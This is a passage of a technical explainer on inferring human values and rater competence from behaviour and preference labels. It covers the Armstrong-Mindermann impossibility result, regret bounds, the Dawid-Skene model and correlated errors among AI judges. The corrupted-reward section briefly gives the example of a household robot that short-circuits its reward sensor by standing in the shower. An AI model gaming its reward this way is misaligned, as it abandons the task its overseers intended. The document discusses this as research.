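The proof, which Armstrong and Mindermann call trivial, works because nothing yet requires the planner to respond to the reward. But the theorem shows that further observation cannot help, because π already covers what the person would do in every situation, including any experiment that Amin and Singh might run. Bayesian statistics can't solve the problem either. To calculate how probable the behaviour is under a given reward, the analyst has to average over the possible planners, which requires a prior belief about how likely each planner is, and the behaviour doesn't supply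 one. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be without a further premise.

### Half the maximal regret

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, had already shown why, in a closely related problem, a developer can't count on finding a cautious policy that does fairly well whatever the person values. In that problem, an agent's reward readings may be wrong in any way. In their example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives the highest possible reading. The robot can't tell whether the shower reading is false or whether the shower really is good and the readings for baking cakes are false.

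The measure of failure is regret, which is the difference between the most true reward an agent could have collected and the amount it did collect. The theorem states that any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each reward with its opposite. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, so the opposite of R is 1 − R. With suitable errors in the readings, both fit the agent's data equally well. Over t steps, any policy's totals under R and 1 − R add up to t. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can get under R. A policy with total G under R has regret M − G. Under 1 − R, the best possible total is t − m and this policy gets t − G, so its regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them must be (M − m)/2 or more. M − m is the regret of the worst policy under R, and choosing the R that makes it largest gives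 the theorem.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply the same bound to unknown planners, since every reward and its opposite are compatible with the person's behaviour. Suppose an assistant must write 100 answers for a user who values only long answers or only short ones, and each answer of the kind the user values is worth 1. If the assistant always writes long answers, its regret is either 0 or 100. If it writes 50 of each, its regret is 50 either way, and no other plan has a better worst case. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a similar case with two states, in which an agent can do no better than alternate between them, which loses half the attainable value.

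The bound concerns the worst case, so it doesn't predict how badly a real system will do. If the assistant were 99% sure that the user valued long answers, it could write only long ones and expect to lose just 1 in 100. The theorem doesn't explain where that confidence could come from, but it can't come from the user's behaviour alone.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

A planner that ignores the reward looks contrived, and scientists normally reject contrived theories in favour of simple ones. A preference for simplicity is also the usual way around results of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to argue that it doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. The argument runs as follows:

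1. Anyone who has a compatible pair (p, R) can produce the policy π with one short extra instruction, which is to apply p to R. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than π itself.
2. Anyone who has π can build three compatible pairs with a few extra lines of code:
   - (p_π, 0), where the planner gives out π regardless and the reward is zero everywhere.
   - (p_g, R_π), where the reward is 1 for whatever the person does in each state and 0 for anything else, and the greedy planner p_g picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
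   - (−p_g, −R_π), where the reward is the opposite of R_π and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.
3. These three pairs are therefore almost as simple as any explanation can be. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate, because they only restate the behaviour.
4. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with each reward what p would do with its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. So whenever (p, R) fits the behaviour, (−p, −R) fits it too, and a program for it needs only a short extra instruction.

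The fourth step raises the most serious problem because it also applies to the true explanation. Whatever the person values, an explanation with exactly the opposite values is about equally simple.

The most obvious objection is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the sensible explanation of human behaviour and every other explanation takes millions of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that their conclusion would be false in that language. They limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which the operations in the steps above add no more than a small constant c to the length of a program, and they admit that there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". But the designer would need to know the sensible explanation beforehand, so simplicity would have contributed nothing to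 finding it.

A milder form of the objection is harder to dismiss. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit in a program halves the probability of the explanation. If reversing a planner and its reward took 10 extra bits, the original pair would be about a thousand times as probable as the reversed one, so the two would not be tied. But this advantage comes from the choice of programming language, not from anything the person did. Another language could have "pick the worst" built in and need 10 extra bits to express "pick the best", which would favour the reversed pair.

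Other measures of simplicity do no better. Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, but the planner that ignores the reward takes only slightly longer to run than the policy itself. They also consider requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but a combination of two of them, using one in some states and the other in the rest, could still meet the requirement. The reversed pair could meet it too, because reversing both parts leaves each about as complex as before.

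None of this yet shows that simplicity favours the wrong explanation. For that, the sensible explanation must also be more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann state this as Conjecture 9 and argue for it without proving it. They couldn't easily have proved it, because by a sensible explanation they mean one that matches human judgements about what is rational, and nobody has a formal definition of those. They offer three arguments:

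- Human biases are full of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation has to specify all such effects.
- People disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and people who discuss a well-known puzzle about gambles differ over which choice is rational and sometimes change their minds.
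- Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to read values off behaviour for a very long time and haven't found one.

The argument from disagreement seems the strongest. If two judges see exactly the same behaviour but disagree about which parts reflect values and which are mistakes, at least one of them must be using information that isn't in the behaviour. The long failure to find a simple method is weaker evidence, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. The conclusion changes little if the conjecture is false, because the sensible explanation is then about as simple as the degenerate ones, and a preference for simplicity still gives no strong reason to choose it over them or over its own reversal.

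### A rater who always picks the longer answer

Suppose a rater makes thousands of comparisons between two answers and always picks the longer one. The first three rows of this table show the three degenerate pairs for this case, and the last row is closer to what most people would suspect.

| Explanation | What the rater values | How the rater chooses | What would serve the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
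| Likes length | Longer answers | Picks the answer they value more | Long answers |
| Likes brevity but chooses in reverse | Shorter answers | Picks the answer they value less | Short answers |
| Habit | Nothing about the answers | Picks the longer one regardless | Any answers |
| Mistakes length for accuracy | Accurate answers | Picks the longer one because they can't check the facts | Accurate answers |

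All four explanations predict the same data, however many more pairs the rater compares. The explanation based on accuracy takes the longest to describe, since it has to define accuracy and specify what the rater can't check. The reverse chooser is an extreme case of the rater with a negative β.

Pairwise preference data can sometimes rule out more than Theorem 1 suggests, because preference models usually assume that an option has the same reward whatever the alternative. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the reward can depend on the whole situation, so picking A might be worth 1 when the alternative is B and 0 when it is C.

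Suppose answers A, B and C have 100, 110 and 120 words, and that A is the most polished and C the least. A different rater picks the longer answer if the lengths differ by more than 15 words, and otherwise picks the more polished one. This rater picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. No positive β can produce this cycle, so the rater isn't simply picking the answer with the higher reward. The cycle rules out the reverse chooser too, because reversing every choice gives another cycle.

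The choices are still consistent with habit, and with every possible reward if the planner can make mistakes on the right pairs. Perhaps the rater values polish and wrongly picked C over A because the extra 20 words were impressive. Or perhaps the rater values length and got the other two pairs wrong because a difference of 10 words is hard to see. If an answer is worth the same in every comparison, the cycle shows that some choices didn't follow the reward, but not which ones. The rater who always picks the longer answer never produces a cycle, so that rater's data don't exclude any of the four explanations.

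### Other situations, the brain and other people

People often work out what others want, so the impossibility result is hard to believe. Armstrong responds to this doubt in *Figuring out what Alice wants*, a post that continues a poker example from the paper. Alice has a strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and Alice calls instead of folding. She may want the money and judge from the cards that Bob will probably lose. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confidence that he will win.

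One call isn't enough to separate these explanations. A friend of Alice's could normally do so by watching how she responds when Bob flirts, or what she does after glimpsing his cards, but according to Armstrong this works only because the friend already assumes that Alice's mind works like other people's. Without that assumption, an agent could want Bob and still behave in every situation exactly as a money-loving Alice would. Theorem 1 covers this case because the policy π includes every situation, not just the poker game.

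Looking inside Alice's head is a better answer, because the theorem is only about behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs, either of which could be producing Alice's decision. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below a half. Both programs call in this hand, yet most readers would agree that Alice wants money if she is running the first and wants Bob if she is running the second.

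That reading relies on the analyst knowing that the number labelled as the chance of winning really represents that chance, but the quantities in a brain are unlabelled. One commenter on Armstrong's post adds that someone thinking about a friend has a mental model of the friend's likes and dislikes, so the analyst must also decide which judgements of better and worse belong to the person and which to the imagined friend. Armstrong proposes to count as preferences the outcomes that people label as better within their own mental models, and accepts that this is a normative assumption, a premise about what counts as a value. Brain data can therefore separate explanations that behaviour can't, but only with such a premise.

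The most practical objection is that people largely agree when they guess at each other's preferences. They agree about when someone is angry, or that being drunk makes people choose badly. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. If observers agree, they must share prior beliefs about what people tend to want and how they tend to go wrong, and these beliefs must include more than a preference for simple explanations and more than observation alone could teach them. Armstrong calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", and suggests finding out which assumptions people use to read each other and building those assumptions into the system that learns from people's behaviour.

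Critics in the same discussion doubt that learning how people interpret one another is any easier than learning their preferences directly, because the analyst still has only behaviour to go on and meets the same ambiguity. Armstrong concedes that it is no easier, but thinks both can be done. Another worry is that an observer may interpret someone using bad information, and that the person might reject the interpretation after more thought. People can also share a mistaken belief. If most people take a long answer for a careful one, they may see nothing odd in a rater who always picks the longer answer, and their agreement would not be evidence that the rater is choosing well.

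## Estimating competence from agreement: the Dawid-Skene model

When several raters judge the same items, how often they agree gives some evidence of how reliable each rater is, even if nobody knows the right answers. Two raters who are usually right will usually agree, while a rater who guesses will agree with anyone only by chance. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, built a statistical model on this idea for patient records, where people may record the same fact differently and nobody can check who is right. Researchers now use the model for labels from crowds of online workers and from AI models.

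In preference data, each item is a pair of answers. The model does not account for how much better one answer is than the other, so it estimates competence without estimating rewards, though later models estimate both. The model also assumes that each pair has one right label for everybody, so a rater who wants something different from the others will look incompetent.

### The model and its algorithm

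The model has three parts:

- Each item has a hidden true label. Each possible label has a prevalence, which is the share of items for which it is the true one.
- Each rater has a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities that the rater gives each label when each label is the true one.
- Raters' errors are conditionally independent. Once the true label is given, one rater's mistake carries no information about whether another rater made one.

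A confusion matrix can describe some biases as well as noise. This one belongs to a rater who leans towards whichever answer comes first:

| Label the rater gives | When the first answer is better | When the second answer is better |
|---|---|---|
| First is better | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Second is better | 0.1 | 0.7 |

If the analyst knew the true labels, they could fill in these tables by counting. If they knew the tables, they could work out the probable true labels. Dawid and Skene knew neither, so they used the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between the two tasks:

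1. Make a first guess at the true labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and estimate the prevalences and every rater's confusion matrix by counting.
3. Use those estimates to calculate the probability of each possible true label for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting an item with a 70% chance of one label as 0.7 of an item with that label, until the estimates stop changing.

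Suppose both labels are equally common and step 2 gives three raters accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, regardless of which answer is better. On one pair, the best rater picks A and the other two pick B. The odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.2/0.8) × (0.3/0.7), or about 0.96, so A has a 49% chance of being better. A majority vote would choose B, but in this model the best rater's label almost balances the other two.

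Dawid and Skene called the EM algorithm "slow but sure". No round makes the observed labels less probable under the estimates, but Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) warn in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* that the algorithm can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. The starting guess can therefore matter a great deal. In *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019) used simple machine classifiers as raters, each labelling about half of a dataset with four possible labels. Majority voting got 4.8% of items wrong. EM got 66% wrong when it started from the majority vote and 4.4% wrong when it started from a better initial estimate.

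The same paper has more encouraging results with human labellers. On five datasets labelled by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, EM beat majority voting every time, even when it started from the majority vote. The error rate fell from 21% to 12% on the Bluebird dataset and from 27% to 16% on the Web dataset.

### Why three raters are enough

The simplest case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. A developer shows two answers in random order, so each position holds the better answer half the time. Each rater is right equally often whichever answer is better. Write a label as +1 if the rater prefers the first answer and −1 if the rater prefers the second, and for each rater i define

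θ_i = 2 × accuracy − 1

A rater who is always right has θ = 1, a rater who guesses has θ = 0, and a rater who is wrong more often than right has a negative θ. θ serves a similar purpose to β.

Now multiply two raters' labels for the same pair of answers. The product is +1 if they agree and −1 if they don't. Each label equals the true label multiplied by +1 if the rater is right or by −1 if the rater is wrong. The true label appears twice in the product, so it cancels, which leaves one right-or-wrong mark for each rater. The marks average θ_1 and θ_2, and conditional independence means that the average of their product is the product of their averages. Writing C12 for the average product of the labels of raters 1 and 2, and so on, we have

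C12 = θ_1θ_2,  C13 = θ_1θ_3,  C23 = θ_2θ_3

and therefore

θ_1² = C12 × C13 / C23

With accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 again, the raters' θ values are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of pairs, raters 1 and 3 on 66%, and raters 2 and 3 on 62%. An analyst who knows only these percentages can calculate C12 = 0.48, C13 = 0.32 and C23 = 0.24. The formula then gives θ_1² = 0.64, so θ_1 is 0.8 (leaving aside −0.8 for the moment) and rater 1's accuracy is 0.9. Dividing C12 and C13 by 0.8 gives θ for the other two raters.

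With only raters 1 and 2, the analyst would have C12 = 0.48 and nothing to divide it by. The raters' accuracies might be 0.9 and 0.8, about 0.85 each, or 1 and 0.74. These explanations are observationally equivalent, like the combinations of β and reward gap that fit a single percentage.

The formula fails if rater 3 guesses at random, because C13 and C23 are then both zero and it divides zero by zero. If rater 3 does only slightly better than guessing, the accuracies are identifiable but hard to estimate. For example, if all three raters have an accuracy of 0.55, each product is 0.01, and with 10,000 pairs its typical sampling error is also about 0.01.

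### Counting unknowns, and two raters with two sets of items

In the general two-label case, a rater can have a different accuracy for each true label, like the rater who leans towards the first answer. Each rater then adds two unknowns, and the prevalence adds one. R raters can produce 2^R patterns of labels on an item, and the probabilities of these patterns sum to 1, so the analyst observes 2^R − 1 independent numbers.

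| Raters | Sets of items | Unknowns | Free observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 9 | 15 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

The last row comes from *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980), which assesses a new medical test against an older test that also makes mistakes. Both tests were applied to two populations where the disease was not equally common. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, the second population adds three new observations but only one unknown, the prevalence of the disease in that population.

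Their example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. The estimated prevalence was 2.7% in the school district and 72% in the sanatorium. The estimated chance of missing a case was 3.4% for the Mantoux test and 3.1% for the Tine. In an earlier study of 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture, the Mantoux missed 3.0% of cases and the Tine 3.3%. This is good evidence for the estimates of missed cases, but the study couldn't measure how often either test gives a false alarm because every patient had the disease.

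A developer could copy this design with two raters and two sets of answer pairs. In one set, the first answer might come from a much stronger AI model, and in the other, both answers might come from the same model. The design would fail if the raters were more careful with one set, or if the first answer was better equally often in both.

Hui and Walter considered conditional independence reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their own example doesn't fit this well, since it uses two skin tests and anything unusual about a person's skin might affect both. With six unknowns and six observations, they couldn't have used the data to check whether it did.

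### More than two labels

Some developers also let raters mark two answers as equally good, which makes three possible labels. A theorem that the mathematician Joseph Kruskal published in 1977 gives a condition under which three raters are still enough. For each rater's confusion matrix, find the largest number k such that every set of k columns is linearly independent, meaning that no column in the set is a weighted sum of the others. With K labels, each of which is sometimes the true one, the prevalences and all three matrices are identifiable, apart from the names of the labels, if

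k_1 + k_2 + k_3 ≥ 2K + 2

With three labels, the right-hand side is 8. If three raters each respond differently enough to every true label, each has k = 3, so the total is 9 and the condition holds. If one rater never marks a tie and picks at random when the answers are equally good, that rater's column for ties is the average of the other two columns. That rater's k falls to 2, and the total falls to 8, which is just enough. If a second rater does the same, the total is 7 and the theorem no longer guarantees an answer.

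Using this result requires good estimates of how often each combination of three raters' labels occurs, and with three possible labels there are 27 combinations. Ibrahim and colleagues showed in 2019 that tables for pairs of raters, with nine combinations each, can be enough if, for each label, at least one rater gives it almost only when it is true. This can be a different rater for each label, and the analyst doesn't need to know who they are.

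For example, the rater who leans towards the first answer picks it 90% of the time when it is better and 30% of the time when it isn't. If a colleague picks the first answer only when it is better, the biased rater also picks it in 90% of the pairs where the colleague does, which is the entry in the biased rater's confusion matrix. A less dependable colleague sometimes picks the first answer when it isn't better, so the share for that colleague's pairs falls between 30% and 90%. The analyst can therefore read the matrix from the most extreme shares.

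If no rater is that dependable, the most extreme observed shares are less extreme than the true entries. With both labels equally common and a best colleague who is right 90% of the time, the analyst would see shares of 84% and 36% and mistake them for the true entries. Ibrahim and colleagues also prove a version that tolerates less dependable raters, but it requires two separate groups of raters, each with near-specialists in every label. Ibrahim and Fu (2021), in *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, call this requirement restrictive and show that one group is enough if the analyst can fill in the tables for pairs of raters who never labelled the same items.

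### The mirror-image solution

None of these results determines which label is which. In the three-rater example, θ_1² is 0.64, so θ_1 could be −0.8 instead of 0.8. The accuracies would then be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the better and worse answers in every pair would be swapped. Both solutions give the raters' labels the same probabilities. Hui and Walter found the same pair of solutions for medical tests, with the sick and the healthy swapped. With three labels, there are six ways to rename them.

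Analysts usually rule out the solution with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 by assuming that most raters do better than chance. Hui and Walter assumed only that the older test was of some practical use. With more than two labels, Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues (2004), in *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data*, handle the renaming by constraining the solution. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, a guide for the statistical software Stan, recommends prior beliefs that favour good raters. With two labels, an analyst who uses its suggested settings expects each rater to be right about 83% of the time before seeing any data. An analyst who starts EM from a majority vote also implicitly assumes that the majority is usually right.

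This assumption is weaker than the one analysts need for a single rater, which is that the rater's β is positive. With several raters, they can discover that a rater's β is negative. Suppose a fourth rater misreads the instructions and is right only 20% of the time. This rater agrees with rater 1 on just 26% of pairs, and the model estimates a θ of −0.6. The developer can then reverse the fourth rater's labels and use them.

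The assumption can still be false. Most people get the Linda problem wrong, so on a set of similar questions the analyst would choose the solution that has the right and wrong answers swapped. The analyst could detect this mistake with a few questions whose answers are known, but not by collecting more labels from the same raters.

### When raters share a mistake

The assumption of conditional independence is a more serious weakness. The model fits a hidden label that explains why raters agree, but nothing in the model requires that label to be the true one. It can instead reflect anything else that several raters respond to.

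Suppose three raters pay attention only to length. They pick the longer answer 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and their lapses are independent. The longer answer is better in only 40% of pairs. A fourth rater ignores length and picks the better answer 90% of the time.

| Rater | How the rater chooses | How often the rater is right | Accuracy according to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Longer answer, 90% of the time | 42% | 90% |
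| 2 | Longer answer, 80% of the time | 44% | 80% |
| 3 | Longer answer, 70% of the time | 46% | 70% |
| 4 | Better answer, 90% of the time | 90% | 42% |

The first three raters agree with each other exactly as often as the competent raters in the earlier example, so they get the same scores. The model reverses the raters' true order and gives the only good rater the lowest score. Assuming that most raters beat chance doesn't help, because three of the four appear to. A developer who weighted raters by these scores would train an AI system to write long answers.

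A test of the model's fit would not expose the problem either. With three raters, there is nothing to test because the model has as many unknowns as observations. With four raters, a test is possible because C12 × C34 and C13 × C24 must both equal θ_1θ_2θ_3θ_4. They do in this example, because the raters' choices are independent once the analyst knows which answer is longer. The model therefore fits perfectly with length as its hidden label.

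With a second careful rater, the model would no longer fit the data. Two raters who each pick the better answer 90% of the time have an average product of their labels of 0.64, while a model built on length predicts about 0.03. The analyst would then know that a single hidden label can't explain all the agreement. But the labels alone wouldn't show which group was judging quality and which was judging something else.

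Differences in item difficulty can also break conditional independence, even when raters share no bias. If some items are hard for everyone, one rater's mistake suggests that the item is hard and that others probably got it wrong too.

### How often AI raters make the same mistakes

Many developers now use panels of AI raters, and several studies have measured how far their errors coincide. A common summary is the effective number of raters. For n raters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

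n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This equals n if the errors are uncorrelated and 1 if they always coincide. As n grows, it approaches 1/ρ, so adding raters soon stops helping if the average correlation stays the same. It measures how precisely we can estimate the panel's average error rate, but doesn't directly predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One task was MNLI, where a rater decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Another was RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) also used RewardBench. It tested five small open-weight models with two prompts each, and newer, stronger models including GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus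 5 and Grok 4.5.

| Study | Panel | Task | Average error correlation | Effective number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models | MNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli | 9 models | RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 raters from 5 open-weight models | RewardBench | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | RewardBench | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 frontier and 5 open-weight models | RewardBench | 0.19 | 3.8 |

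All nine of Kohli's models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 MNLI items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, but it would have been right a predicted 94% of the time if the models had kept their individual error patterns and erred independently. That prediction allows for differences in item difficulty, and finer measures of difficulty explained only a little more of the shortfall.

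The Dawid-Skene model didn't close the gap. Its accuracy on MNLI was 70.7%, slightly worse than the majority vote. On RewardBench, it tied with the majority vote at 92.7%, while the best single model scored 95.5%. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the truth on MNLI, so some of the models' shared "errors" there may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. RewardBench doesn't have this problem, and the correlation there was higher.

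Neither study found that choosing models from different companies was a reliable remedy. Kohli's three most correlated pairs all came from different developers, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different companies, and 0.40 among three Gemini models. The three frontier models in the table were each right 91–93% of the time, yet they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Accurate raters can therefore provide little independent evidence about each other's mistakes.

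Errors by strong frontier models and weaker open-weight models were closer to independent, with a correlation of only 0.07. Even so, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone, because the open-weight models were less accurate.

Correlated errors also make conclusions look firmer than they are. Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 pairs from one RewardBench category and tested whether ten raters significantly preferred one set of answers. The result was significant in 79% of the samples when they treated the 1,000 votes as separate observations, but in only 52% when they treated each pair as one observation.

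### Shared mistakes among human raters

The evidence about people is more limited. Kohli estimates that ten human labels on MNLI and two similar datasets are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, about twice the figure for the AI panel. But the calculation draws labels at random from a pool of 100 for each item, so it can't show whether particular people tend to make the same mistakes. It also treats the majority label as correct, so it misses any mistake that most people share.

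*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions could produce shared errors. Large developers hire raters through outside companies, and these raters may share instructions, schedules, and tools. The paper treats correlated bias as a plausible but unproven hypothesis. It would be supported by judgments that drift during a session and by many raters shifting at the same time after the instructions change. A developer who keeps rater identities and timestamps could check for both.

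### Modelling the dependence

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) relaxes the assumption by requiring independence only between groups of raters. It allows any dependence within a group, provided that there are at least three groups whose errors are independent of one another. Each group then takes the place of one rater in the three-rater formula. The paper suggests forming groups from different model families and from people who can't see the other labels. People are a more promising choice than model families, which are risky because the frontier models share errors. The paper also offers a diagnostic for conditional independence.

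Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, model the dependence by giving each pair of raters a coupling, which is positive if the two tend to vote together even when the true label is held fixed. In one of their constructions, every rater beats chance, but on some items nearly all the raters choose the wrong label together. They prove that a method that assumes independence keeps getting a fixed share of items wrong however many raters join the panel, because it treats near-unanimity as strong evidence. The best possible rule makes almost no mistakes with a large panel, because the strength of the agreement in this construction depends on the true label and the rule can use that.

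That rule takes the couplings as given, but an analyst would have to estimate them. If every pair of raters can have a different coupling for each of the two true labels, four raters give 21 unknowns and only 15 free observations. Five raters give 31 of each, and six give 43 unknowns and 63 observations. Balasubramanian and colleagues used six AI raters to judge relevance, toxicity and summaries, and they report better results than with the classical methods.

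Shared bias matters too when a developer checks labels one at a time. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, consider a developer who sends further reviewers a preference label that favours the longer answer. Suppose the label has a 70% chance of being right, and reviewers approve right labels 90% of the time and wrong ones 30% of the time. Two independent approvals raise the chance to 95%. But if the reviewers share the original rater's taste for length, they may also approve a wrong label 90% of the time, in which case their approval leaves the chance at 70%. Yang and colleagues prove that, when reviewers share a bias like this, a method that assumes independence can give a wrong label a probability of being right that is arbitrarily close to 100%.

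Their own method tracks the probability that the label is right, the probability that reviewers share a bias, and how the two are linked. It then decides whether to accept the label, ask for another review, get a fresh label or refer the case to an arbitrator. In simulations where shared bias made repeated reviews unreliable, the method reduced the expected loss from errors and checking costs by 4.65% compared with tracking the two probabilities separately. It is optimal only if the developer already knows how often biased and unbiased reviewers approve wrong labels.

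Models with a second hidden factor have a similar problem. An analyst can fit one factor for quality and another for a shared taste, such as length. Even if the model fits very well, the analyst can't tell from the raters' labels which factor is quality, so somebody has to decide that on other grounds. Hossain and colleagues use a small set of trusted labels to measure shared errors and choose a voting method. When they applied this procedure to eight datasets of factual claims, it chose plain majority voting every time.

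## Estimating rewards and competence together from many raters

The Dawid-Skene model estimates competence but not rewards, while the plain Bradley-Terry model estimates rewards but not competence. An obvious way to combine them is to assume that all raters share one reward for each option, and to give each rater s a separate competence parameter β_s:

P(rater s chooses i over j) = σ(β_s(r_i − r_j))

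In *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019) call this the heterogeneous Bradley-Terry-Luce model and derive it from noisy perception. Each time rater s looks at an option, they perceive its reward plus a random error scaled by 1/β_s, and they pick whichever option looks better. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, the formula above gives the exact probability of each choice. If the errors are normally distributed, the model uses the probit link instead.

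Like the Dawid-Skene model, this one is much better suited to questions with a right answer, such as which of two people is older, than to questions of taste. It also assumes that a rater's β is the same for every pair and that raters' errors are independent given the rewards.

### A table with proportional rows

Suppose options A, B and C have rewards of 3, 1 and 0. Rater 1 has β = 1 and rater 2 has β = 0.5. The table shows the log-odds of each choice, with the percentage in brackets.

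| Rater | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (88%) | 1 (73%) | 3 (95%) |
| 2 | 1 (73%) | 0.5 (62%) | 1.5 (82%) |

Each entry is a competence multiplied by a reward gap, so the second row is half the first. A table whose rows are proportional in this way has rank one. An analyst who knows only the percentages can divide one row by the other and learn that rater 1 is twice as competent as rater 2. Dividing the first column by the second shows that the gap between A and B is twice the gap between B and C. The analyst could find the ratio of the gaps from one rater's choices, but needs a second rater to find a ratio of competences.

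As with a single rater, the overall scale and sign stay unknown, but the analyst can now tell whether two raters' β values have the same sign. If a third rater misread the instructions and has β = −1, that rater's row is −2, −1 and −3. The analyst can see that this rater contradicts the other two, but can't tell who is right.

Raters don't have to compare every pair, but their comparisons must overlap enough. Suppose rater 1 compares only A with B, giving log-odds of 2, and rater 2 compares only B with C, giving log-odds of 0.5. Rater 1 could be four times as competent and the two reward gaps equal, or the raters could be equally competent and the first gap four times the second. If rater 2 also compares A with B, giving log-odds of 1, then rater 1 is twice as competent as rater 2, and the first gap is twice the second.

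*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) proves a general version for AI judges, assuming that every judge can be asked about every pair and that every competence is positive. The choices then determine the rewards up to a shift and a scale factor, and the competences up to the inverse of that factor. At least two options must differ in reward, because otherwise every judge would split 50–50 whatever their competence. The paper also warns readers to treat a judge's estimated competence as strength relative to the fitted ranking, "not as a measure of objective correctness".

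### When the rows are not proportional

The shared-reward model can fit any percentages when there is only one pair of options, but with more options it makes predictions that can fail. If each of K raters follows a separate Bradley-Terry model over N options, their log-odds have K(N − 1) free parameters, while the shared-reward model has only K + N − 2. For two raters and three options, that is 4 against 3, which leaves one constraint to test. For 10 raters and 20 options, it is 190 against 28.

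Suppose another rater has log-odds of 1, 1 and 2. This rater is consistent, since 1 + 1 = 2, but the row is not a multiple of 2, 1 and 3. No shared reward with a constant β for each rater can produce both this row and the others, so the data refute the model, but they don't show which assumption failed. This rater may value B differently, or may share the others' reward and be twice as good at telling B from C as at telling A from B. The logistic link could also be wrong.

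Passing the test doesn't rule out a shared bias, because the rows stay proportional if every rater perceives the reward plus the same bonus for long answers.

In *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) add a second term for what the proportional rows leave out. They treat the average of the judges' rows as the consensus, measure how strongly each judge follows it, and describe the remaining disagreement with a few shared patterns. In their example, three judges score three pieces of code. A is correct but terse, B is polished but has a fatal bug, and C is incomplete.

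| Judge | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding expert | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Generalist 1 | −0.5 | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| Generalist 2 | −0.5 | 1.25 | −0.75 |

The expert prefers A to B, and the generalists prefer B to A. If an analyst pools equal numbers of choices from all three raters, A beats B only 31% of the time, and collecting more choices makes the wrong answer look more certain. Differences in competence can't explain the reversal unless a rater's β is negative, in which case that rater should also prefer C to both A and B.

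The richer model exposes the disagreement, but its consensus still ranks the buggy code first, and it gives all three judges the same sensitivity to that consensus. The split between consensus and disagreement is unique because Yu and colleagues define the consensus as the average and require the rest to be orthogonal to it. Those conventions are sensible, but a developer can't learn from them that the expert is right.

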